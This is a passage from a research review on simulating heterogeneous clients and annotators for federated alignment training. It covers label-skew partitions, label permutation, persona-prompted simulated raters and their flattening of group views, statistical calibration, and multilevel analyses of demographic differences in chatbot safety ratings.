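They also trained clients in pairs to see which clients benefit from which partners. A client with photographs of ships and trucks reached 83.2% accuracy alone. Its accuracy was almost unchanged, at 83.4%, when it trained with a client that had planes and cars, which shared no labels with it. Its accuracy fell to 82.4% when it trained with a client that had trucks and birds, although half of their labels matched. Chance may explain some of these small differences, but they don't support the idea that clients with similar labels make the best partners.

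### Splitting without labels

If labels are a poor basis for a partition, researchers can divide the data by the items themselves. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (Siomos, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) offers two ways to do this with images.

The simpler method, geometric partitioning, uses a pretrained network to turn every image into a list of numbers, giving similar images similar numbers. An algorithm then sorts the images into as many clusters as there are clients, and each client receives one cluster. The other method, semantic partitioning, uses a language model that can read images to describe each one by a few criteria, such as cuisine and lighting for photographs of food. Each client has random weights for the values of every criterion, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, and an image is most likely to go to a client with high weights for all of its values. One client might collect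 mostly brightly lit photographs of Japanese food.

Siomos and colleagues compared these methods with a Dirichlet partition by label (alpha 0.1) on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday images, using ten clients. They measured how much the clients differed in their labels and in the appearance of their images.

| Partition | Difference in labels | Difference in appearance | FedAvg accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
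| Random | 0.005 | 0.00 | 74.6% |
| By label | 0.572 | 0.55 | 71.6% |
| Semantic (alpha 0.1) | 0.240 | 1.33 | 70.4% |
| Geometric | 0.655 | 9.70 | 64.8% |

Splitting by label gave clients very different classes but fairly similar-looking images. Geometric partitioning, which used no labels, made the clients differ more in both their classes and how their images looked.

How much a difference between clients hurts training depends on whether it is relevant to the task. Dividing Tiny ImageNet by the main object in each picture lowered accuracy by 7.0 points compared with a random split, while dividing it by time lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. The same is probably true of preference data. For example, a split by prompt length may make clients look different without affecting which responses their annotators prefer.

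Siomos and colleagues compared their geometric partition with the natural division of handwriting by author, and the artificial clients differed in appearance more than ten times as much as the real writers did. The researchers acknowledge that greater heterogeneity doesn't by itself make a benchmark more realistic or useful.

Like a split by label, the method can't simulate conflicting preferences, because it gives each image to exactly one client and doesn't change the annotations. Applied to alignment data, it would produce users who ask about different things, and their differences would be subtler than a list of topics could produce. But those users would never contradict each other about the same response.

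### Making simulated clients disagree

To create conflict, a researcher has to change the labels themselves. Image studies usually do this with label permutation, which swaps the names of some classes for some clients. *FLUX* (2025) gives an example with handwritten digits, in which one client uses the usual labels for 1 and 2 and another client swaps them. The images have the same distribution for both clients, so only P(y|x) differs.

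Permutation lets researchers test each kind of difference separately. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) varies the label proportions in one condition, rotates and recolors images in another, and permutes labels in a third. In the third condition, each client shuffles the labels of three randomly chosen classes, or five for a harder test.

A shared model can do badly when groups label the same images differently. In *FEDDAG*, Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026) changed the labels of some of their 100 clients by fixed rules, such as replacing every label with the next one in the list. This created three groups with different rules, and the team changed the test labels to match. On a dataset of clothing images, FedAvg's shared model reached 42.7% accuracy, while their own method, FEDDAG, which sorts clients into groups and trains a model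 for each, reached 88.9%. FedAvg's low score is unsurprising, because if three equal groups gave three different labels to every image, a model with one answer per image could match at most a third of the labels.

A shared model can also score poorly when clients don't disagree. In the same paper, FedAvg reached only 47.3% on the clothing images under a Dirichlet partition by label with an alpha of 0.25, which involved no conflicting labels, compared with 85.5% under the milder skew of an alpha of 1. Severe label skew can thus damage a shared model about as much as conflicting labels do, although only conflict makes a good shared model impossible. The label-skew results call for caution because, on CIFAR-10, FedAvg unexpectedly did much better with the more uneven split (66.5%) than with the milder one (41.8%).

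The same change to the data can also represent something other than a preference. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) flips all of one simulated client's labels to represent an attack meant to corrupt the shared model. In another condition, it flips 30% of a client's labels at random to imitate annotation errors. The data alone don't show whether a client with reversed labels is an attacker or someone who sincerely disagrees. A server that discards such clients as outliers protects the model from attack but also excludes people with minority views.

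The choice of test labels determines whether the experiment treats the unusual client as a dissenter or an attacker. Pramanik and colleagues treated it as a dissenter, so they scored the model against that client's own labels. A researcher who considered the client an attacker would use the original labels instead, and a method that does very well by one standard could do badly by the other.

Permuted labels are a crude imitation of human disagreement. The equivalent for preference data would be to swap the preferred and rejected responses for some clients. This would create simulated annotators who always choose the worse response, even when it is gibberish. Real annotators agree about many pairs and disagree about some, usually for sensible reasons.

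*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a more plausible design. Its 40 simulated clients fall into four groups, based on whether they want explanations at an elementary or a PhD level and whether they want humor. In one version, each group has ten clients. In another, the two groups that prefer elementary explanations have 15 clients each and the two that prefer the PhD level have five each, so a shared model will tend to favor simple explanations. Two people who want different levels of explanation would choose differently between the same two responses, and neither would be mistaken.

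Zollo and colleagues drew their simulated users' tastes from a Dirichlet distribution, but those users also conflict in this sense. Readers therefore can't tell whether a paper's simulated users disagree just from its use of a Dirichlet distribution.

All of these designs guarantee conflict, but the researchers decide where it occurs and how strong it is. The paper on reward models also tests its method on summary comparisons by 34 real annotators, whose groups, if any, are unknown.

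### Which alignment studies contain conflict

Most of the partitions already described contain no conflict that a researcher could detect. Ye and colleagues, like Jiang and Sarkar, divided their data at random, so clients differed only by chance. Wu and colleagues tested FedBiscuit on forum data in which no two clients had the same question, and the groups that the method found may reflect topics instead of tastes. Their other partition, by worker, could contain some conflict.

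Koo and colleagues describe the clients used to test FedVPA-GP as conflicting. Annotators who judge for helpfulness may well follow a different rule from those who judge for harmlessness, but the two groups judged different comparisons, so the partition can't show how often their rules would conflict. Sherpa.ai's split by answer letter contained no conflict.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey that predates federated alignment training, observed that most experiments with artificial client data had focused on label distribution skew. It also warned that different kinds of uneven data may need different remedies. Alignment researchers adopted both the procedures and the vocabulary, and a phrase such as "heterogeneous clients" suggests more about people when the data consists of preferences than when it consists of digits.

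### What the splits were built for

Defenders of artificial partitions can fairly reply that researchers designed them to test optimization, meaning how well a training method works when clients pull the shared model in different directions. The clients don't need to resemble real people for that purpose. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) argues that Dirichlet partitions are most useful for seeing how heterogeneity affects an algorithm. It also suggests testing the algorithm on data shuffled across clients, which removes the differences between clients and shows how much they hurt its performance.

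Label skew is also worth studying in its own right, because a training method that fails under it has a serious flaw. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* calls label skew common in practice, and Yuan and colleagues agree that natural datasets generally have some.

This defense doesn't extend to claims about users' values, which Wang and colleagues don't make. They warn that these partitions assume all clients generate data by the same process, which may not be true when users are dissimilar. They also reserve the most extreme label splits for understanding specific forms of heterogeneity.

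Splitting data by label may not be enough even to test optimization. Siomos and colleagues ranked seven federated training methods under different partitions of Tiny ImageNet, starting from untrained models. FedSAM, a method that favors solutions robust to small changes in the model, came last under label skew and first under geometric partitioning. SCAFFOLD fell from first to sixth. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.57, so a researcher who chose a method by its performance under label skew could easily pick the wrong one for clients whose images look different.

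That correlation covers only seven methods on one dataset, and several had nearly tied scores. When the team started from pretrained models, as language model developers do, the correlation was 0.18. That is still too low to assume that a method's rank under label skew will hold under another kind of difference. There is even less reason to assume it will hold for clients whose preferences conflict, because these experiments didn't include any.

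### Comparing labels on shared items

A researcher can test whether two clients' annotators have conflicting preferences by showing both groups the same items and comparing their judgments on each one. The items should come from both clients' data, so that neither group judges only familiar topics. For pairwise choices, the researcher should also randomize the order of the responses, because a shared habit of picking the first one could distort the comparison.

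If both groups refuse about 20% of the medical prompts and 80% of the weapons prompts, and largely the same ones, the original gap in their labels came from differences in the prompts they were given. If one group's log-odds of refusing are higher by about the same amount on every prompt, that group is stricter, and a split by label would have been a fair approximation. If each group is more likely than the other to refuse certain prompts, their preferences conflict in a way that no split by label could produce.

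The comparison needs many judgments because chance alone can produce large gaps on a single item, as with the raters in DICES-350. Even with 200 people in each group, refusal rates near 50% can differ by 10 points by chance.

An easier approach is to train a separate model on each client's records and compare the models' predictions for the same items. This gives weaker evidence, because the predictions may differ for reasons unrelated to preferences. In the first example, 90% of one client's prompts were about weapons and 90% of the other's were medical. Each model's predictions would be less reliable on the topic that was rare in its training data, so the two models might disagree even though the annotators would not.

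With a natural partition, the researcher can at least try to reach the people who labeled each client's data. A Dirichlet partition draws every client's labels from the same pool of annotators, so no client has a separate group of people to ask.

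## Do simulated annotators disagree as real people do?

Two personas can judge the same response differently, so persona prompting can produce conflicts that a split by label can't. Those conflicts are useful only if they occur where real people's do. The checks in PERSONA and PersonalLLM don't show whether they do, because PERSONA's participants were also imitating the personas, and PersonalLLM's diversity figures had no equivalent figures from real people to compare with.

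Researchers might want a simulator to reproduce one person's judgment, a group's average judgment, the spread of judgments within a group, or the distance between two groups. A personal assistant has to predict its own user's judgment, but a test of alignment across groups can still work if the simulator's mistakes about individuals cancel out. Such a test requires each group's average judgment of each response, with errors smaller than the distance between the groups. It also requires the spread within each group, because a language model's responses can suit a group on average but still be bad for a large minority of its members.

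### How correct averages can hide disagreement

Suppose people in two groups of equal size rate how acceptable a response is, from 0 to 100, and everyone answers either 10 or 90. The simulator gives each person their group's average rating.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% answer 10, 50% answer 90 | Everyone answers 50 |
| Group 2 | 40% answer 10, 60% answer 90 | Everyone answers 58 |
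| Group averages | 50 and 58 | 50 and 58 |
| Variance within each group | 1,600 and 1,536 | 0 and 0 |

The simulator gets both averages and the 8-point gap between them right. But the variance across both groups is 1,584 for the real ratings and 16 for the simulated ones, so the simulator reproduces only 1% of the disagreement. A developer who relied on it would think both groups were lukewarm about the response and miss the 45% of people who find it nearly unacceptable.

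Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this problem for a single response. If 60% of a group would refuse a request, a researcher can draw simulated votes in that proportion. However, drawing each vote separately loses the connection between one person's votes. Suppose half of a group would refuse all ten prompts in a test and the other half would answer all ten. A simulator that flips a coin for every vote gets all ten averages right. But if a language model refuses everything, half of the real people disagree with it every time, while only about one simulated person in 1,000 does. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that accurate results on each survey question can conceal poor correlations between questions, and trains its simulator on linked questionnaires for that reason.

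### Predicting a person and predicting a group

Individuals are hard to predict. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a May 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. A model predicted each respondent's ratings from their demographics, attitudes and news habits. The study measured discernment, which is a person's average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The best of six methods, which trained a model on 74 of the respondents, predicted discernment with a correlation of 0.37, so it accounted for about 14% of the variance between people.

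Persona prompting can even predict people's ratings less accurately than a single average that ignores their differences. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate texts from five datasets as people with given demographic profiles would. They compared the models' errors with the errors from giving every text its dataset's mean rating. Only 4 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset were more accurate than the mean. Llama 3.3 70B was much more accurate on the safety of the DICES-350 conversations, with an average error of 0.49 against 0.83 on a three-point scale. But when it rated how well doctors communicated with patients, its error was larger than the mean's, at 1.02 against 0.87 on a five-point scale.

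Error in predicting individuals' ratings is a poor measure of how well a simulator reproduces disagreement, because it favors simulators that stay close to the group's mean. If a group's ratings follow a bell curve, a simulator that draws ratings from that exact curve will have an average error about 40% larger than one that always gives the mean.

Models do better when researchers ask directly about a group's average. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) ask a model what percentage of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic, rather than having it play a person. They compared the estimates for 120 comments with the votes of group members, at least 50 for each comment in the original dataset. The GPT models they tested were more accurate than individual people making the same guess, including members of the group. For women, a single model estimate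 was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own votes.

This is less impressive than it may sound, since a few votes give only a rough average. If 70% of a group would call a comment toxic, the variance of a single vote is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The average of four votes typically misses by √(0.21/4), or about 23 percentage points. A model can match that by being consistent and moderately wrong:

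expected squared error = bias² + variance

Such a model is good value for a researcher who could afford only four annotators, but it is too imprecise to show whether two groups differ by 10 points on a response. Running the model again barely helps, because it repeats the same bias.

The estimates were also worse for the groups that are hardest to recruit. On DICES-350, an open model's error rose as the group became more specific, and it was generally higher for rarer racial groups. Part of that increase may come from noise in the human averages, because small groups have few raters. Amin and colleagues still recommend human annotators for small, specific groups.

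### The spread within a group

A model can predict a group's majority view but fail to reproduce its minority views. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five models answer 100 OpinionQA questions as members of eight groups. Llama 3.3 70B was good at predicting the most popular answer, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999. Its answers were further from the human distributions than random answers.

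Personas may also agree with one another more than the people they imitate do. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) used Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, to imitate six people who had judged 1,120 tweets about Brexit for hate speech. Three were Muslims or immigrants, and three were researchers with a Western background. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Alpha was 0.35 among the people and between 0.58 and 0.81 among the personas, depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

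On a second dataset, about abuse of chatbots, the highest temperature lowered the personas' agreement to 0.60, slightly below the people's 0.65. But only two of the eight personas resembled any human annotator, so a higher temperature can produce a similar amount of disagreement without reproducing who disagrees about what.

#### Misportrayal and flattening

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that such failures follow from how developers train language models. Authors rarely identify themselves in online text, and sighted people, for example, write much of the text about blind people. A model playing a blind person may therefore repeat what outsiders imagine, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal. They also argue that training rewards likely text, so a model tends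 to give a group's typical answer rather than the range of answers its members would give, which they call flattening.

To test these claims, the researchers recruited 3,200 Americans and compared their answers with those of four models from 2023, across 16 identities. People answered either as themselves or while imitating a group they did not belong to, and the researchers measured which set of answers each model's resembled more. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border. When asked what life is like with a given identity, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people.

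They found no such effect on annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers. Comparing a chatbot's responses is more like those tasks than like writing an essay on immigration, so misportrayal may be a smaller problem for simulated annotators than for simulated interviewees.

Flattening was more widespread. On every question, all four models gave less varied answers than people did, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically took only three of the five possible positions. Raising GPT-4's temperature did not fix this, because its answers turned into nonsense before they varied as much in meaning as people's did.

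The evidence for flattening is stronger than the explanation for it. A model trained to predict text has the lowest loss when its probabilities match the real frequencies, as does a reward model fitted to a split vote. So learning to predict text doesn't by itself require a model to drop minority views.

Later training is a more plausible cause of the flattening. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* scored how evenly models spread their probability over a five-point scale, from 0 (all on one point) to 1 (perfectly even). Base models, which have only learned to predict text, averaged 0.92. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow directions and hold conversations, averaged 0.27. The base models' spread may be too even to match real groups, but it suggests that learning from text doesn't inevitably cause flattening.

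Wang and colleagues included an "uncensored" model to show that flattening also occurs without alignment training. However, its developers still fine-tuned it after removing moralizing examples from the data, so other parts of that training could have caused the flattening.

### The distance between groups

Whether a model serves one group worse than another depends on how the groups differ. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas preserve these differences in political opinions, moral dilemmas and judgments of how appealing websites look. They defined groups by up to four traits, such as age, education, income and religion, and selected pairs of groups that disagreed strongly. For each pair, they measured how far apart the real groups' answers were and how far apart a model's answers were when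 it played the two groups.

If models preserved human disagreement, the distances between simulated groups would correlate strongly with the distances between the real groups. The highest of the 16 correlations was 0.30, for a small Qwen model on political opinions. Eleven were negative, and the lowest was −0.37, for GPT-4o on websites.

These figures show that the models predicted poorly which pairs of groups disagree most. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the models often gave similar answers for groups that strongly disagree, but a correlation can't show that, because it would be the same if every simulated distance were ten times as large. They also tested only strongly divided pairs. If the real distances varied little among those pairs, even a good simulator would have had a weaker correlation.

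*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (September 2026) provides more direct evidence about the size of the differences. It compared 23 open-weight models with 971 annotators who had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. Each model rated the texts both without a profile and with one that gave the annotator's gender, age, race or education, or two of these. The table shows the results for offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, where positive numbers mean higher ratings.

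| Group | Real annotators, compared with everyone's average | Instruction-tuned models, after adding the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The profiles for Black and White annotators changed the ratings in the right direction but by too much, creating a gap of about 0.11 between the groups when the real gap was 0.07. The profiles for men and women created a gap of 0.04, although real men and women hardly differed. A simulator can both understate disagreement within groups and overstate the differences between them, as stereotypes do.

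The profiles also made the results for some groups less accurate overall. On the offensiveness task, adding the profile reduced the instruction-tuned models' match with Black annotators by 0.074 on the 0-to-1 score that Santurkar and colleagues used. The match fell by 0.035 for both women and Asian annotators, and by 0.087 for Black women. For White annotators, whom the models already matched better without a profile, the match improved on average across the three tasks.

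The main problem was that profiles tended to raise the models' offensiveness ratings, moving them away from people's actual ratings. Profiles also tended to raise politeness ratings, which improved the match because those ratings had been too low. However, only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the group really differed. Larger models matched annotators better overall, but model size had almost no relation to how much a profile helped.

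The comparison is less precise for individual texts, which had six ratings on average from all groups combined. Xu and colleagues also found that, with a few exceptions, their models' errors were no larger for minority groups than for majority ones. This is consistent with the other result, because a model can be equally accurate for two groups even if the profile made it less accurate for one of them.

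Asking a model for a group's average rating instead of having it role-play doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose two groups differ by 8 points and a model misses each average by 5. If the errors go in opposite directions, the simulated gap will be 18 points or −2, so it may have the wrong sign. Amin and colleagues examined whether estimates for men and non-binary people differed on the comments where the two groups' real ratings differed. Human guessers did significantly better than most of the models, even though the models were better at estimating each group's average.

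The wording of a profile matters too. Lutz and colleagues compared nine kinds of prompt. Some told the model to be a Hispanic woman, some used a name such as "Ms. Garcia", and others presented the traits as answers in an interview. The interview format brought survey answers only slightly closer to people's. For the best model, the distance fell from about 0.14 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The effect on written self-descriptions was larger. Under one wording, some models wrote most of their descriptions of Hispanic personas in a language other than English, but the same models always used English in the interview format.

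### Does safety training suppress some views on harm?

A model trained to be cautious about harm might be bad at imitating annotators who would rather get an answer than a refusal, which would make a simulated population look stricter than the real one. None of the studies discussed here tests this directly. Several compare base models with further-trained versions, but the further training covers much more than safety.

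Two studies' results are consistent with the worry that later training makes models worse at simulating people's judgments. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found that profiles improved the match with people for 10 of 11 base models but only 5 of 12 instruction-tuned ones, whose match worsened mainly on offensiveness. Amin and colleagues found that later training made estimates about ten times less variable and generally more biased. Some of their models overestimated how many people would find a comment toxic, and they suggest that cautious safety training could be the reason.

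Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer weaker evidence. They measured the distance between a model's internal representations of different personas, and found that adding details to the profiles reduced this distance by 59% in an instruction-tuned Qwen model and by 35% in the base version. They conclude that alignment amplifies the loss of diversity. But the personas started much further apart in the instruction-tuned model, and the most detailed ones were almost equally far apart in both models (5.9 and 6.0).

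*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) finds that models play fictional characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral, and links this to safety training. However, someone who wants a chatbot to answer a frank question about drugs isn't a villain, and may be much easier for a model to play.

A model's refusals to answer can distort a simulated sample even when the remaining answers are accurate. Suppose 50 of 100 personas would favor refusing a request and 50 would favor answering it, but the model gives no verdict for 20 of the second group. Support for refusing the request then rises from 50% to 62.5% among the remaining verdicts. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found this kind of uneven loss in simulated psychology experiments, although the model refused much less often with either of the two personas tested than with no persona.

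Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same base model, changing only the safety examples. They could then compare how well each copy reproduces the judgments of real annotators who favor answering and of those who favor refusing.

### Repairing a simulator

#### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning a model on survey data can make its answers more realistic, depending on how the model produces its ratings. Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 74 respondents in two ways. When the model wrote its ratings as text, its correlation with people's discernment was 0.17, lower than the 0.31 from a prompt that asked about one claim at a time. When a small added network chose among the ratings instead, the correlation was 0.37. That version's clearest advantage was in reproducing the overall distribution of discernment.

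The simulation matched some groups better than others. Choi and colleagues compared how traits such as age and trust in intuition related to discernment among real and simulated people, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives. The sample had 215 conservatives, and the margin of error runs from 0 to 0.65, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a researcher who checked only the overall score would have missed the gap.

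More training data helps. Choi and colleagues cite a project by Kolluri and colleagues that trained models on 2.9 million answers from over 400,000 participants in social science experiments. The models' prediction error on new experiments was 26% to 30% lower than GPT-4o's.

#### Adding details about each person

Richer profiles help most when the details come from real people. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave models real respondents' verbatim answers to some questionnaires and tested how well the models reproduced the correlations between questionnaires. The simulated correlations tracked the real ones at about 0.70 to 0.73 in three families of models. Newer models weren't always better. The latest of three Llama releases was the worst on two of the three main measures. Choi and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Park and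 colleagues in which a model read transcripts of two-hour interviews. It predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again.

Invented details have a worse record. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues simulated reactions to marketing emails, personas with only an age and a gender were 70% accurate at predicting which emails would do well, while elaborate customer profiles written by a model were 59% accurate. The richer profiles described ideal customers, who may differ from the people who received the emails, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. But it is evidence that a longer profile isn't always better.

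Interviews are expensive, but a researcher could interview members of each group once and then simulate their judgments of many later models without having to bring them back. Researchers would still have to check whether a simulation that predicts someone's survey answers also predicts which chatbot response that person prefers.

#### Correcting the results

Researchers can also leave the simulator as it is and correct its output with a small human sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this statistical calibration. Some real people answer a question, the simulator predicts the answers of the same people, and the difference reveals its error. Choi and colleagues used this version:

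corrected average = human average + λ × (simulated average for new people − simulated average for the human sample)

Suppose 60% of 100 women object to a response. The simulator predicts 75% for the same women and 73% for 10,000 other women. With λ at 1, the corrected estimate is 60% + (73% − 75%), or 58%. The better the simulator tracks individual women's answers, the higher λ is. If it doesn't track them at all, λ is 0 and the estimate is just the human average, 60%.

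This protects against the simulator's bias, but it adds little information if the simulator predicts individuals badly. With unlimited simulated answers, n real people provide about as much information as n / (1 − r²) real people would alone, where r is the correlation between their answers and the predictions. At the correlation of 0.37 that Choi and colleagues reached, 100 people would provide as much information as about 116. Among conservatives in their study, the correlation was 0.17, so 100 people would provide only as much as about 103.

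The correction helped the least accurate simulator, moving its average belief in false claims from 1.77 to 2.12 when the true figure was 2.04. But it made an already good estimate worse, moving it from 2.02 to 2.11. Researchers can't use the same people both to train a simulator and to correct it, because a model that has memorized their answers will appear to have no errors. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) therefore studies how to divide a small human sample between the two tasks. Correcting averages doesn't restore the spread within a group, and a correction calculated for one language model's responses may not apply to another's.

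#### Filling gaps with synthetic judgments

Xu and colleagues built DEM-MoE, a model that predicts each annotator's rating by sending the text to specialized subnetworks, which it selects partly based on the annotator's demographics. They then added synthetic, persona-prompted ratings to the human ratings in its training data. In some versions, they gave more weight to synthetic ratings that matched people's and to those from rare groups.

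Adding synthetic ratings helped most on offensiveness and safety, where people disagreed a lot. It made little difference on politeness and didn't help with judgments of doctors, which depend heavily on personal experience. Randomly picked personas generally helped more than those chosen to add diverse views, which suggests that some of the benefit came from more training data rather than better coverage of missing groups. Xu and colleagues recommend using synthetic ratings sparingly in personal domains and never as a substitute for diverse human judgments.

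### What would validate a simulator for this use

A convincing test would have simulated annotators and real members of each group judge the same new responses, written by a language model that wasn't used to build the simulator. The tests above mostly used survey questions or ratings of existing texts. Public datasets are also risky because the simulator may have been trained on the human answers in them.

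The main measure should be the gap between groups on each response, including its direction. To estimate how much accuracy is possible, researchers could randomly split each group in half and test how well the gaps in one half predict those in the other. A good simulator should predict the second half's gaps nearly as well as the first half does. It should also clearly beat the same model without profiles, since otherwise the profiles add nothing.

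The spread of judgments within a group needs to be checked separately. Researchers could compare real and simulated groups on how often two members disagree and how many members would reject most of a language model's responses. These comparisons would expose a simulator that gives every member the group's average judgment, or one that produces disagreement at random.

Researchers should repeat the comparison between simulated and real annotators with other wordings and other simulators, report the results for each group separately, and name any group with too few available members for the test.

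## Do demographic groups explain the disagreement?

Simulating groups by age, race or gender makes sense only if people's judgments vary with those traits. To test that, researchers have to separate disagreement from noise. Two people may choose different responses because they want different things, or because one of them was tired or had almost no preference. If each person votes only once, researchers can't tell which reason applies.

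Suppose that 70% of a population favors response A and picks it with probability 0.9, while the other 30% favors response B and picks A with probability 0.1. A's share of the vote is:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

In another population, nobody has a firm preference and everyone picks A with probability 0.66. A gets 66% there too, and no number of extra voters would tell the two populations apart. A second vote from each person would. If people judge an equivalent pair of responses, the chance that one person's two votes agree is p² + (1 − p)², where p is that person's probability of choosing A:

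firm preferences: 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

no firm preferences: 0.66² + 0.34² = 55%

The difference matters to a developer whose model always writes A. If preferences are firm, the same 30% of people get the response they don't prefer nearly every time, but if nobody has a firm preference, there is no such minority.

### How often people contradict themselves

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should measure how well annotators agree with themselves as well as with one another. Annotators in that study gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, according to *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens's (2026) survey of research on annotator disagreement.

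People who pick their usual answer about 85% of the time in a choice between two options would contradict themselves on about 25% of repeated items. Two such people with identical views would also disagree on about a quarter of the items. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so if they had contradicted themselves 25% of the time, noise could explain nearly all of their disagreement. The rate for comparing chatbot responses may be higher or lower, and a developer can measure it by showing annotators some pairs twice.

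When annotators label the same item twice, the time between the two labels affects how often they match. People may remember an answer they gave minutes ago, and after several months they may have changed their minds. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, point out that hate speech labels depend on emotional and moral reactions, and that human judgments are rarely consistent over time. A changed answer is therefore not always a mistake.

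Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate four influences on a label: the item's ambiguity, the annotator's general tendencies, passing distractions, and the annotator's stable reading of that item. Telling the last two apart requires the same annotator to judge the same item more than once. The team analyzed a dataset in which four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. The team estimates that a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, but with only four annotators, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 21%. The test was also more lenient than relabeling from scratch, because annotators can be persuaded by explanations they wrote themselves.

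### How a multilevel model divides the variation

A multilevel model estimates several sources of variation at once. For safety ratings, it might have this form:

tendency to answer "unsafe" = average + group effect + person effect + item effect + noise

The item effect is how much more often raters overall flag one conversation than another. The person effect is how much stricter someone is than other members of their group, across all the conversations they rated. In the model, person effects follow a bell curve whose width is estimated from the data. If someone rated only a few conversations, the model pulls their estimated effect toward the group's average, so a few odd answers don't count as an extreme view.

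To see what the resulting shares mean, divide the population with firm preferences into two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people favor A, and in the other 60% do. The groups then choose A 74% and 58% of the time. The variance of the votes divides as follows:

| Source | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups | 0.0064 | 3% |
| Differences between people in the same group | 0.1280 | 57% |
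| Noise from one vote to the next | 0.0900 | 40% |

The groups differ by 16 percentage points, and a developer who wants to serve both should care about that difference. Group membership explains only 3% of the variance, but that figure matters mainly for predicting what a given individual will choose.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) applied multilevel models to DICES, datasets in which many raters judged the same chatbot conversations. The data covered 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 ratings of "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe". A model that used only which rater and which conversation each rating came from explained 59% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%.

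That small increase doesn't show that demographics are unimportant, because if a model has no term for a rater's group, the rater's own term absorbs the group's effect. In the fuller model, demographics and collection phase together accounted for 28% of the variation. This figure exaggerates the role of demographics because it includes the effect of phase, which Homan and colleagues found was related to the largest differences in ratings. The phases had different raters, and the last one also had different conversations. Raters generally judged each conversation once, so the unexplained 40% includes any firm view that a rater had about a particular conversation, as well as noise.

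The team also looked for effects that appear only in people with a certain combination of traits. Race alone made no clear difference to the ratings, but race and gender together did. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than white raters of either gender. A model that only added up each trait's separate effect would miss this pattern. However, allowing race to interact with the other traits did not raise the total variation explained, which stayed at 60%.

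Some of these estimates rest on very few people, including only ten Indigenous raters. As the experts' rating of a conversation's harm rose from benign to extreme, Indigenous raters' chance of calling it unsafe rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% to 53%, compared with 11 points for white raters. When the team divided the Indigenous raters by education, the less educated ones appeared to be 3.12 times as likely as comparable white raters to call a conversation unsafe, with a plausible range from 0.79 to 15.71. The paper also contradicts itself about age. One passage links greater age to fewer "safe" ratings, but the discussion links younger age to more "unsafe" ratings.

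South Asian raters reacted much more strongly to the last phase's conversations than to the first phase's. This difference may reflect where the raters lived as well as which conversations they saw, because the earlier phases recruited in both India and the United States, the last recruited only Americans, and the models had no term for country.

### How much demographics explain

Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether demographics matter. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that gender is related to hate speech labels, and that people from a community label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. For tasks with less social content, such as judging whether two words are similar, demographics don't consistently explain the differences.

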